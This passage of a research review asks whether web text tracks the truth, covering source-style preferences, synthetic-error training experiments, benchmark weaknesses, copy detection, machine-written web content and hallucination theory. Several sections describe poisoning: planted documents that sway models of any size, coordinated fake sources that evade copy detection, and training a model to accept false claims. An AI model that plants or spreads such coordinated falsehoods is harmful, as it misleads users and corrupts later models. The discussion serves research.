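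The articles also cover a narrow range of subjects. Almost a third describe military conflicts and about a tenth describe hurricanes. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, assembled the original collection from the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles about events.

The audit of flight websites gives better evidence that errors cluster, because the researchers compared the sites' information with the airlines' own. The best site was 99% accurate and the worst 43%. If a corpus contained equal amounts of text from those two sites, 29% of its statements would be wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, the chance that two statements from the same site were both wrong would be about 8%, but in this corpus it would be about 16%.

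Those two sites are extremes, and flight times are only one subject. A broader test would check several claims on each of many randomly chosen pages. Still, errors cluster by source whenever some sources are consistently more accurate than others, and the audits found large differences of this kind.

### Style, spelling and the names of sources

A page may give clues about its reliability before it asserts anything a model can check. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested which clues affect what models learn. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, including a date of birth, a university and an employer. The two sets appeared equally often but in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel.

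They then trained the pretrained model Llama-2-7B on all the biographies and measured how often it gave the details from one style a higher probability. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the details from the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
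| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Because the people were invented, the model had no earlier information about which details were right. Its preference must have come from its earlier training. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't simply a match in style between the test and the training text. Larger models preferred newspapers to social media more strongly than smaller ones did.

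The effect is moderate and varies by the type of fact. The model favored the newspaper's date of birth over the novel's 80% of the time, but the newspaper's employer only 55% of the time. Correct spelling gave no advantage for the subject someone had studied.

Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models prefer some styles because text in those styles usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added invented newspaper names, which could have no earlier reputation, to the start of the biographies. For some people, other biographies with no named source agreed with one group of newspapers more often than with the other. For the rest, each group supplied one version and there was no other evidence.

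The model came to prefer the better-supported newspapers even for people it had no other evidence about. When both groups of newspapers had equal support, it had almost no preference. The model also learned to prefer the better-supported group when every biography cited the same newspaper and only the volume number showed which group the biography belonged to, with numbers below 1,000 in one group and above 1,000 in the other. So the model could learn a rule about sources as well as a list of trusted names.

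*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "implicit meta-learning" for the related idea that ordinary training may teach a model which texts are worth learning from.

The newspaper experiment closely resembles the problem of the mountain springs, because the model judged sources by agreement and then applied that judgement where agreement couldn't help. It also has the same weakness. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave newspapers and novels equal support, the model's original preference for newspapers disappeared. When other biographies supported the novels nine times as often as the newspapers, the model came to prefer the novels.

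These experiments used further training on invented biographies, and nobody has repeated them on a whole pretraining corpus. They show that a model can learn such preferences from agreement, but not that pretraining produced the preference for newspapers this way. A model that relies on style and spelling will also give more weight to a polished fabrication than to an accurate post full of spelling mistakes.

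## What happens when false statements agree with one another?

A model can learn which sources to believe from how well they agree, but this helps only if correct statements agree with each other more often than mistakes do. It is hard to test what happens when they don't using ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly how many of its statements are false or how the errors are related. Krestnikov avoided this problem by generating the training text with a program and training models on it from scratch.

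### Two answers to every problem

Each main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the corpus with independent errors, the wrong answer might be 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, the false rule might be to multiply only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

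Krestnikov measures how much probability a trained model gives to the correct solution, as a share of what it gives to that solution and every wrong one the program could have produced:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. Comparing against a single wrong solution instead would make the model look biased toward correct mathematics.

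The table gives the results for the four smaller models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Independent errors: share of the right solution | Independent errors: how often the right solution scored above the wrong one in the text | One false rule: share of the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
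| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the comparison uses a single wrong solution, all four models seem to favour correct mathematics strongly. On the full measure, only the largest model shows a preference, and its share is just nine percentage points above the 50% expected from frequency matching. If Krestnikov had calculated that share using only the wrong solution in the text, it would have been 77.6%, exaggerating the preference threefold.

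Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text. The measure counts this probability as error, so the low figures for these models don't mean that they are biased toward errors. Krestnikov estimated the effect by training models on similar problems without any errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% for the model with 86 million parameters, but only 64.1% for the smallest.

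In a second kind of corpus, each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution. The share was almost the same at 86 million parameters, 59.4%, and the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards. In another test, each problem had four different random errors for every correct solution. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

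### When one false rule produces all the errors

None of the four models favoured the correct solution when the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule. Their shares were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

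When the false solutions all followed the same rule, models tended to favour whichever answer was more common in the text. When 60% of the solutions in the text followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, the figure was 90%. Comparing two solutions is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

The difference also affected how well models solved new problems when they always chose the most likely next character. The model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of them after training on text with independent errors, but only 35.5% after training on text with a false rule. Independent errors spread probability across many wrong answers, as in the example of the 81 names, so the right answer can be the most likely even when its probability is below 50%.

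Krestnikov found a similar result with the Wikipedia paragraphs. After training on text in which half the paragraphs had fixed swaps of names, models favoured the original version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The results for random replacements are hard to interpret, because a paragraph can be wrong in too many ways to list.

### Errors that a model can predict

Some errors look varied but follow a pattern, which places them between random mistakes and a single false rule. Krestnikov tested these by giving each problem about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers and changing only how the program chose which one to write. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the mistake, so a number ending in 7 might lead to one kind of mistake and a number ending in 3 to another. A model could learn this pattern.

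These experiments used larger models. The table shows the right solution's share for three of the five sizes, using solutions of equal length.

| Errors in the text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Chosen at random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by a visible digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

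When the errors followed a learnable pattern, the right solution's share fell below 50%, to 43.4% and 43.1% at two of the sizes tested. When the program chose errors by a calculation too complicated for the models to learn, the share stayed above 50%, as it did for random errors. Whether a model can predict an error therefore seems to matter more than whether the program chose it at random.

At 474 million parameters, the right solution still held 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong solution that the pattern called for, so the models hadn't simply switched to the false system. The rest of the probability on wrong solutions went to errors that didn't fit the pattern. The pattern may have drawn the models towards the false answers, or it may have made them less certain of the right one. Krestnikov's data can't separate these explanations, partly because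 the corpora differed in their problems as well as their errors.

### The compression explanation

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to compression as a possible reason for models to favour the truth. A program that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, so training a model to predict a corpus is like looking for a short description of it. The rules of algebra briefly describe thousands of correct solutions. Random mistakes must be listed one by one, but a false rule can describe thousands of mistakes just as briefly. If training favours short descriptions, a model should favour correct solutions over random mistakes, but not over mistakes that follow an equally short false rule.

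The main results fit this prediction, but a more precise one failed. If short descriptions were the reason, a model should reject a false rule more strongly when the rule takes longer to state. Krestnikov tested this with a rule that added a number from a fixed table to a product, and made the rule longer by increasing the table from 1 entry to 4, 16 and 64. When the right solution was compared only with the wrong solution in the text, its share rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64. When it was compared with every wrong solution the table could produce, its share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The apparent preference for the right solution arose because models that hadn't learned the table spread their probability over its entries.

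A related result failed in the same way. An earlier version of the paper reported that replacing one false rule with two raised the right solution's success rate in pairs from 47% to 79%, but on the full measure the rate barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from that version:

- that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe;
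- that models favour false rules over correct mathematics, which was an effect of shorter solutions;
- that models of every size favour correct solutions over random errors.

The table with one entry is also an exception to the main finding. Its rule always adds the same number to the first product, so it is consistent and gives only one wrong solution per problem. Yet the right solution held 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, so a consistent falsehood doesn't always do as well as the truth. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result.

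Krestnikov did this work alone, on models far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and makes no claims about commercial models. The largest models had only two training runs for each kind of error, and each run covered less than half of the training text. Nearly all the carefully measured results come from school-style mathematics, where a program can list every wrong answer.

The false statements people make also have to fit with other things people write. Someone who believes a false rule about fractions will eventually divide a cake and get the wrong number of slices. When Krestnikov added steps that tied the false rule's answers to other kinds of problem, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. This result still needs checking on the full measure, but it suggests one way a model could detect a falsehood that everyone repeats, if they write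 accurately about its consequences.

### Misconceptions that many people share

The closest equivalent of a false rule in ordinary text is a mistake that many people share. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first prominent test of whether models repeat such mistakes. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models were asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. They often answered "Gillette", probably because their training text contained the company's advertising slogan.

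The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tests. This makes sense if the models learned the misconceptions from the text, because a model that is better at predicting what people write will also be better at predicting their common mistakes. Lin and colleagues concluded that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them to do something other than imitate web text.

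The pattern didn't last, and the most capable models now usually do best on the test, partly because of training after pretraining. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human level on a newer version of the test, in which a model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer.

High scores on this version are less impressive than they seem. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier based only on the answers, not the questions. Using six features, such as length, cautious wording and the number of negative words, it identified correct answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, because the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often something like "Nothing happens", while the wrong answers describe something that happens.

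They then wrote 131 new questions on the same subjects, but gave the false answers the negative, cautious style that usually marks the true ones. They trained classifiers on the internal numbers of several small language models. On the new questions, the Llama-3.2-3B classifier chose correctly only 27% of the time when trained on the full test, and 45% when trained on a version without the most revealing pairs. It had evidently learned to recognize the style of true answers more than whether they were true.

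An older multiple-choice version had a similar weakness. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on it without access to the questions. Models may also have been trained on the test questions, which have been on the web for years. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that this has happened.

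Current models have therefore improved on these misconceptions, but their scores can't show how they would handle misconceptions that aren't in a test. Tests of general knowledge don't settle this either. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall, the most accurate model answers 68% of questions correctly. Its mistakes may include both popular misconceptions and errors about obscure facts that few people have written about.

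### How copying creates false witnesses

People can share an error because they reason alike or because they copy it from each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many websites. A reader who found either report on twenty sites might mistake the copies for twenty separate confirmations.

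*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect copying without knowing who copied whom. Its opening example has five websites that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first site is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth have copied most of their answers from it. A majority vote follows these three related sites and gets the same three scientists wrong.

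Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. A question usually has only one right answer, so accurate writers will agree without copying, but independent writers will rarely make the same mistake if many are possible. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 is 5,614, one has probably copied from the other, but a teacher would have no reason to be suspicious if both wrote 56.

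Suppose that each site is wrong about a fact with probability ε, and that there are n possible wrong answers, all equally likely. Two independent sites give

- the same right answer with probability (1 − ε)²;
- the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n.

If one site copies a share c of its answers from the other, these probabilities become

- (1 − ε)c + (1 − ε)²(1 − c);
- εc + (ε²/n)(1 − c).

Dong and colleagues often set ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. With these values, each right answer that two sites share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared mistake multiplies them by 400. Ten shared right answers are therefore much weaker evidence of copying than one shared mistake. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

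This reasoning requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is also what the reader is trying to find out. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the program starts from a vote and improves its answers in rounds, but in each round it also looks for shared mistakes and gives less weight to likely copies. It can sometimes also identify which site copied the other. If a site is much more accurate on the facts it shares with another site than on the rest, it probably copied the shared facts.

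Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops, whose listings often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the right list of authors |
|---|---|
| Most common list | 71% |
| Giving more weight to accurate shops | 79% |
| Giving less weight to likely copies | 83% |
| Doing both | 87% |
| Doing both and allowing for similar lists | 89% |

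The shops that others copied most weren't especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied shops found the right list for only 58% of the books. In simulations where most sources were copies, methods that gave more weight to sources that seemed accurate, but ignored copying, did worse than a simple vote. They counted agreement among copies as evidence of accuracy, as in the example of Ben copying Clara's guide.

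Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is a popular misconception. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, independent writers who get the question wrong will all give it. With the same values of ε and c, a shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by about four instead of 400. Two websites that repeat a popular myth may never have copied each other, and the method may count both votes.

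### Planted and coordinated falsehoods

People can also arrange for false statements to agree. Dong and colleagues tested whether groups of simulated sources could make their program accept a false value. The program also had 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent. Adding 1,000 crude copies of a false source didn't change a single fact, because the program detected the copying. But a few false sources were enough if they looked independent or were accurate about everything else. Changing several facts was usually harder, because each additional shared falsehood made the group easier to detect.

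A language model may be easier to influence than such a program, because developers don't usually give it a separate method for detecting copies. Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. If so, someone trying to influence a larger model would need to control a smaller share of its training text.

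That finding doesn't mean that a few pages can overturn a well-known fact, because much of the research on planted text concerns unusual behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, where little ordinary text competes with the planted material. A false claim about an obscure company might have no accurate pages to compete with, while one about the capital of France would have an enormous number.

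Coordinated falsehoods can also mislead a model after training, if they appear in its prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models examples that followed a misleading rule, then measured how often they answered according to reality instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, and the other leading models tested scored between 14% and 45%. In the Qwen3 family of base models, larger models were generally more easily misled than smaller ones. People often want a model to follow their examples, such as when they are inventing a game or writing a story, but the same ability to pick up a rule from examples can lead a model to pick up a false one.

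### How much of the web do machines write?

Text written by language models can also spread the same errors across many pages without anyone intending to deceive. The best current estimate of how much of this text exists comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026, and checked them with two programs that look for patterns typical of machine-written text.

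Such detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share that machines wrote. If p is the true share, then

share flagged = p × (share of machine-written pages caught) + (1 − p) × (share of human pages wrongly flagged).

The share of pre-2022 pages that a detector flags is an estimate of its false-alarm rate, because language models wrote very few of those pages. Suppose a detector flags 5% of them, and tests show that it catches 80% of machine-written pages. If it flags 23% of today's pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 24%. Visokay and colleagues made a similar correction, with separate error rates for different languages, page lengths and types of site.

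An estimated 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a likely range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. The share was 11.6% on the sites that the rest of the web links to most, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. Government and university sites also had less of this text than commercial sites.

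Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs that found AI content in 74% of new pages in 2025. New pages are a small part of the web, so AI content can be much more common among them than on the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues describe an audit that found AI use in roughly 9% of articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025.

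These figures all include pages with any detectable AI involvement. A page that a hairdresser writes herself before asking a chatbot to improve the grammar may count the same as a machine-written page that someone publishes without reading. The 24% therefore doesn't mean that machines made a quarter of the web's assertions.

### Does machine-written text have reasons to be accurate?

People who publish a language model's text often have customers or a reputation to lose, even though the model does not. A dog-walking service has good reason to correct wrong prices on a machine-written page, but much less reason to check a paragraph about why dogs eat grass, which the owner may have requested only to fill the page.

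Checking can make published text more accurate than the model that wrote it. If 80% of a model's statements are true, and its user discards three quarters of the false ones and keeps all the true ones, 94% of what remains is true. The user has added knowledge that the model didn't have. If the user instead publishes everything, 80% of it is true, and the text adds no new evidence about facts that the model learned from its training text.

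Unchecked pages written by one model are more like copies than independent sources. If a thousand site owners ask the same chatbot why dogs eat grass, they may publish a thousand differently worded versions of one answer. Programs that remove duplicates may keep all of these pages, even though their errors are likely to be strongly correlated.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train models on the web, so earlier models will increasingly shape later ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how a model's answers are sampled and how much human writing remains in the training data.

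Suppose each new model learns only from text that the previous one wrote. At a temperature of 1, each model is meant to reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so common answers keep roughly the same share on average, but rare facts can disappear by chance. If a fact appears in one sentence of a large corpus, and a model writes a new corpus of the same size with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that the new corpus will omit the fact. Later models can't then recover it from the text. This progressive loss of variety is called model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2024 study cited by Visokay and colleagues.

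At lower temperatures, the more common answer's share also grows each time. The table shows this for a yes/no question across several successive models that learn the frequencies exactly and generate text at a temperature of ½. In the last column, half of each new corpus is human writing, which gives the right answer 40% of the time.

| Corpus | Right answers if people start at 60% | Right answers if people start at 40% | Starting at 40%, with half the text always human |
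|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| After one model | 69% | 31% | 35% |
| After two | 84% | 16% | 32% |
| After three | 96% | 4% | 29% |
| In the long run | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Repeated training can remove scattered mistakes when most people are right, but it can also remove the correct answer when most people are wrong in the same way. Fresh human writing keeps the correct answer in the corpus, though in this example it ends up less common than it was among people. People who checked the models' answers before publishing them could make the correct answer more common again, because their corrections would depend on the facts rather than on what earlier models had written.

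## What evidence would tell informative text from noise?

To find out whether ordinary text depends on the facts, researchers need tests that would come out differently if it didn't. At least five such tests are possible, though each could give the same result for another reason.

### Checking a random sample of claims

The most direct test is to check a random sample of assertions from a corpus against records that were not compiled from the same text. The share of correct assertions will be close to the chance level if the text is random with respect to truth, and normally higher if it is informative.

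Suitable records include birth registers, rain gauge readings and laboratory measurements. Wikipedia would be a poor choice, because people who write web pages copy from it and its editors cite web pages. Random errors in the records are a minor problem, since they make accurate text look slightly less accurate but can't make random text look informative. Shared errors are more serious, because if a page and a record repeat the same false press release, the auditors will count the page as right.

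The auditors also need the correct chance level, which depends on how common each answer is. Suppose that 80% of the sentences on some family of yes/no questions assert "yes", and that "yes" is the true answer 70% of the time. The share of right answers in text written without regard to the facts would then be

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

Auditors who expected 50% would mistake this noise for a signal.

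When there are many possible answers, shuffling is an easier way to find the chance level. The auditors compare each assertion with the true answer to a different question of the same kind, for example "Canberra" with the capital of Peru. They count the matches and repeat this several thousand times with new random pairings. Shuffling leaves the share of each answer unchanged but removes any dependence on the facts, so the match counts estimate how random text would score.

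The number of claims the auditors need depends on how far the text is from chance. If p₀ is the chance level and p₁ is the true share of right assertions, they need about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The first constant sets a 5% limit on the risk of calling random text informative. The second gives the auditors an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. The table shows the results for a chance level of 50%.

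| True share of right assertions | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 15,500 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 75% | 23 |

Checking a few claims can be enough to tell informative text from noise when a question has many possible answers. If people wrote birthdays at random, the probability that two or more out of 20 were right would be about one in 700. Finding two true birthdays and 18 false ones would therefore be strong evidence that the text was informative.

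These figures assume that the claims are independent. If the auditors check ten claims on each page, and the correctness of any two claims on the same page has a correlation of 0.2, they need 2.8 times as many claims by the formula for correlated writers, or about 430 instead of 153.

Researchers should also report how many claims they couldn't check, since writers are probably more accurate about things that have records to check against. They should give a separate result for each subject, because an overall figure can hide a subject on which the text is noise. Suppose text is right 80% of the time on most subjects but only 50% of the time on one subject made up of yes/no questions, where guessing would do as well. If that subject supplies a tenth of the claims, the overall figure is still 77%.

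Audits, such as those of flight times and encyclopaedia articles, have found accuracy far above chance, but none drew claims at random from a pretraining corpus.

### Training on shuffled facts

To test whether a model can learn facts from the text, researchers could train one model on the original corpus and an identical model on a copy with shuffled facts, then check both models' answers against the same independent records. For example, they might give each person in the copy someone else's birthday, chosen at random, and use it on every page. The two corpora would contain the same dates in the same proportions and be about equally consistent, but the dates in the copy would no longer depend on when people were born.

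If the original text were random with respect to truth, the model trained on it and the model trained on false birthdays would both get about one birthday in 365 right. If it were informative, the first model would do better. The researchers would have to score the answers against records rather than more text from each corpus, because the two models could predict their own corpora equally well. Keeping each person's false birthday the same on every page would let the researchers confirm that training had worked, since the second model should have learned the false dates about as well as the first learned the original ones.

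Shuffling could also damage more than the facts. People's ages and star signs would no longer fit their birthdays, so the second model might learn less about how dates work. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that both models were equally good at grammar, arithmetic and reading comprehension.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a full-size pretraining corpus. The closest large experiment removed names instead of shuffling facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on up to 20 billion tokens. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text, and the other from a copy in which software had replaced the names of people, places and other things with labels such as "PERSON184". A name kept the same label within a document but not between documents, so the second model couldn't connect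 statements about the same person in different documents.

After training on 20 billion tokens, the ordinary model answered 33.8% of the questions on a standard test of factual knowledge, and the other answered 3.7%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers also replaced the names in the second model's questions, and nobody could say where "PERSON184" was born without knowing who that was.

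The second model still learned to read. When both models received a passage containing the answer, the second model scored 45.6% on the same test and the ordinary model scored 38.9%. So researchers can remove many facts from a corpus without ruining the model's other abilities, as the ideal experiment would require. Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on text with shuffled names, but they used it for comparison on tasks that supply the relevant text, so those results don't show how many facts the model learned.

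Krestnikov's Wikipedia experiment did replace names at random, on a much smaller scale. In one version, each paragraph had only one name to replace, and a model had to divide its probability between the right name and about 2,800 others. A model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the right name 5.6%, and one trained on text with random replacements gave it 4.0%. Such a small model learned very little even from unaltered text, so the difference is weak evidence about the text.

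Some earlier experiments shuffled words instead of facts. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) trained models on books and Wikipedia articles after changing the order of the words within each sentence. A scrambled sentence about Canberra still contains both "Canberra" and "Australia", so much of the link between them survives. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) also describes a model trained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, which breaks these links but also destroys the sentences.

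### How often the text states a fact

Researchers can get some evidence from existing models. If the corpus is informative, a base model should answer a question more accurately when more documents address it. If writers had chosen their answers at random, more documents would not improve accuracy. Base models are best for this test because later training may add facts that someone has checked.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the contents of their training text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

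People with background text to consult did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst, which suggests that questions about obscure facts are not simply harder. To test the effect of the documents directly, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new model on what remained. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. On questions that had lost many documents, the new model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus.

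Their counts are only approximate. When they read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant. The rest just mentioned both names.

A later experiment found a similar effect in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. After training on the full text, the model named 96% of capitals correctly in Persian. After training on the text without the sentences that mentioned the subjects of the questions, it named 48%. On questions about continents, the score fell from 92% to 52%. The model may have learned some of the remaining correct answers from English, and guessing among six continents would be right about 17% of the time.

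These experiments show that models learn facts from particular documents, but don't by themselves show that the documents are right, because repetition can teach falsehoods too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on nearly half a million documents about 1,025 claims. One was that a space mission had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. Each document began with a label stating the claim. When each training step changed the model only slightly, it accepted a false claim only if the label was present. With larger steps, it came to accept the claim without the label.

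The evidence from trivia questions therefore depends on the answers being true as well as common. To test the text more directly, researchers could count how many documents pair Dante with each city. If writers had chosen his birthplace at random from the cities they knew, Florence would appear with him about as often as other equally well-known cities. The researchers would also need to check that the trivia writers hadn't copied their answers, including any mistakes, from the same pages.

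### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model's confidence can provide further evidence. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right.

Suppose a base model answers 200 questions with four options each. It gives its answer a probability of 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half. If it is calibrated, it will get about 90 of the first group right and 30 of the second. If its training text were random with respect to truth, it might still be confident about questions where many pages happened to agree. But it would get about 25 right in each group, assuming each option is equally likely to be correct.

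Kalai and colleagues reproduce a calibration chart for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was less close after further training with rewards.

The useful evidence is that the base model was highly confident in some answers and that those answers were usually right. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that knew nothing could be calibrated by giving each of the four options 25%. But if the test questions and their answers were in the training text, the model might have memorised them. The answer key would then be informative text, but the model's results would be weak evidence that the rest of the corpus was accurate.

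### Why error-free text can lead to false answers

A model's wrong answers don't show that its training text was false, since a model can give wrong birthdays even when every birthday in that text is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which it could have produced even if nobody had ever published them.

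Suppose a corpus contains 100 million sentences about birthdays, all of them correct. Twenty million are about people whose birthdays appear only once, and the other 80 million are about two million better-known people, with 40 sentences each. The first group's share of the sentences, s, is 20%.

This share gives an estimate of how often the next birthday question will be about someone new. If the sentences arrived in random order, the last one would be about a new person only if that person appears once in the whole collection, so the probability is 20%. One more sentence from the same source would have almost the same chance of being about a new person. This method of estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

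If questions follow the same pattern as the sentences, about one in five will concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen. If it guesses a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Even with a perfect memory for everything in the corpus, it would therefore give false answers to

0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9%

of the questions. The errors in this example concern people who are missing from the corpus. The people mentioned once only help to estimate how many questions will be about the missing ones.

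Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate that holds for any training method with a probability of at least 99%. For N sentences about birthdays, it is

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. With 100 million sentences and perfect calibration, the limit is 18%.

The proof compares a model's error rate when writing sentences with its error rate when sorting true sentences from false ones, in a mixture that is half true sentences and half random errors. The first rate is at least twice the second, with small corrections for calibration and the number of possible errors. For example, a model can't tell an unknown person's true birthday from the 364 false dates, so it can't be expected to write the true one.

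A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it had no information. But if the people in the corpus nearly always give a date, a model that matches the corpus will do the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and decline the rest. It would make no false statements but would be a poor model of ordinary text.

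Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the link between rare facts and false answers. The rate of false answers rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared exactly once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate in some cases. This did not make the statements in the corpus any truer, so the rate of false answers is a poor measure of how true the text is.

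This theory doesn't explain every false answer. It applies to facts that nothing else predicts. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of well-known books. Some errors may occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer, one, by writing the word out letter by letter. Other false answers, such as popular misconceptions, come from false text. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in real corpora can push the error rate above their limit.

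The pattern of errors is more useful than their number. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but if the text were random with respect to truth, they would be wrong about it as often as about a stranger's. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B were less accurate about obscure people and things than about well-known ones, although GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly even about the best-known group. Researchers with access to the corpus can search it for a model's false answer. If the answer isn't there, the model didn't copy it from a false sentence.

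### Looking for truth inside a model

A model's internal numbers may contain evidence of whether a statement is true, even when its answers don't. Researchers look for this evidence with probes, simple classifiers like those in the persona experiments. Many probes use a direction, which is a weighted sum of the numbers, like the linear truth code. If the training text were random with respect to truth, a probe trained on some facts should do no better than guessing on others.

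In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to mark which statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann explain how it works. The researchers collect pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". They train a probe to give the two statements scores p and p′, each between 0 and 1, that make this penalty small:

(1 − p − p′)² + min(p, p′)².

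The first part of the penalty encourages the probe's scores for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The second part discourages the probe from giving both a score of one half. Because the penalty depends on consistency rather than truth, the probe can keep it low without separating true statements from false ones. Even if the probe does separate them, the researchers still have to find out which group is true.

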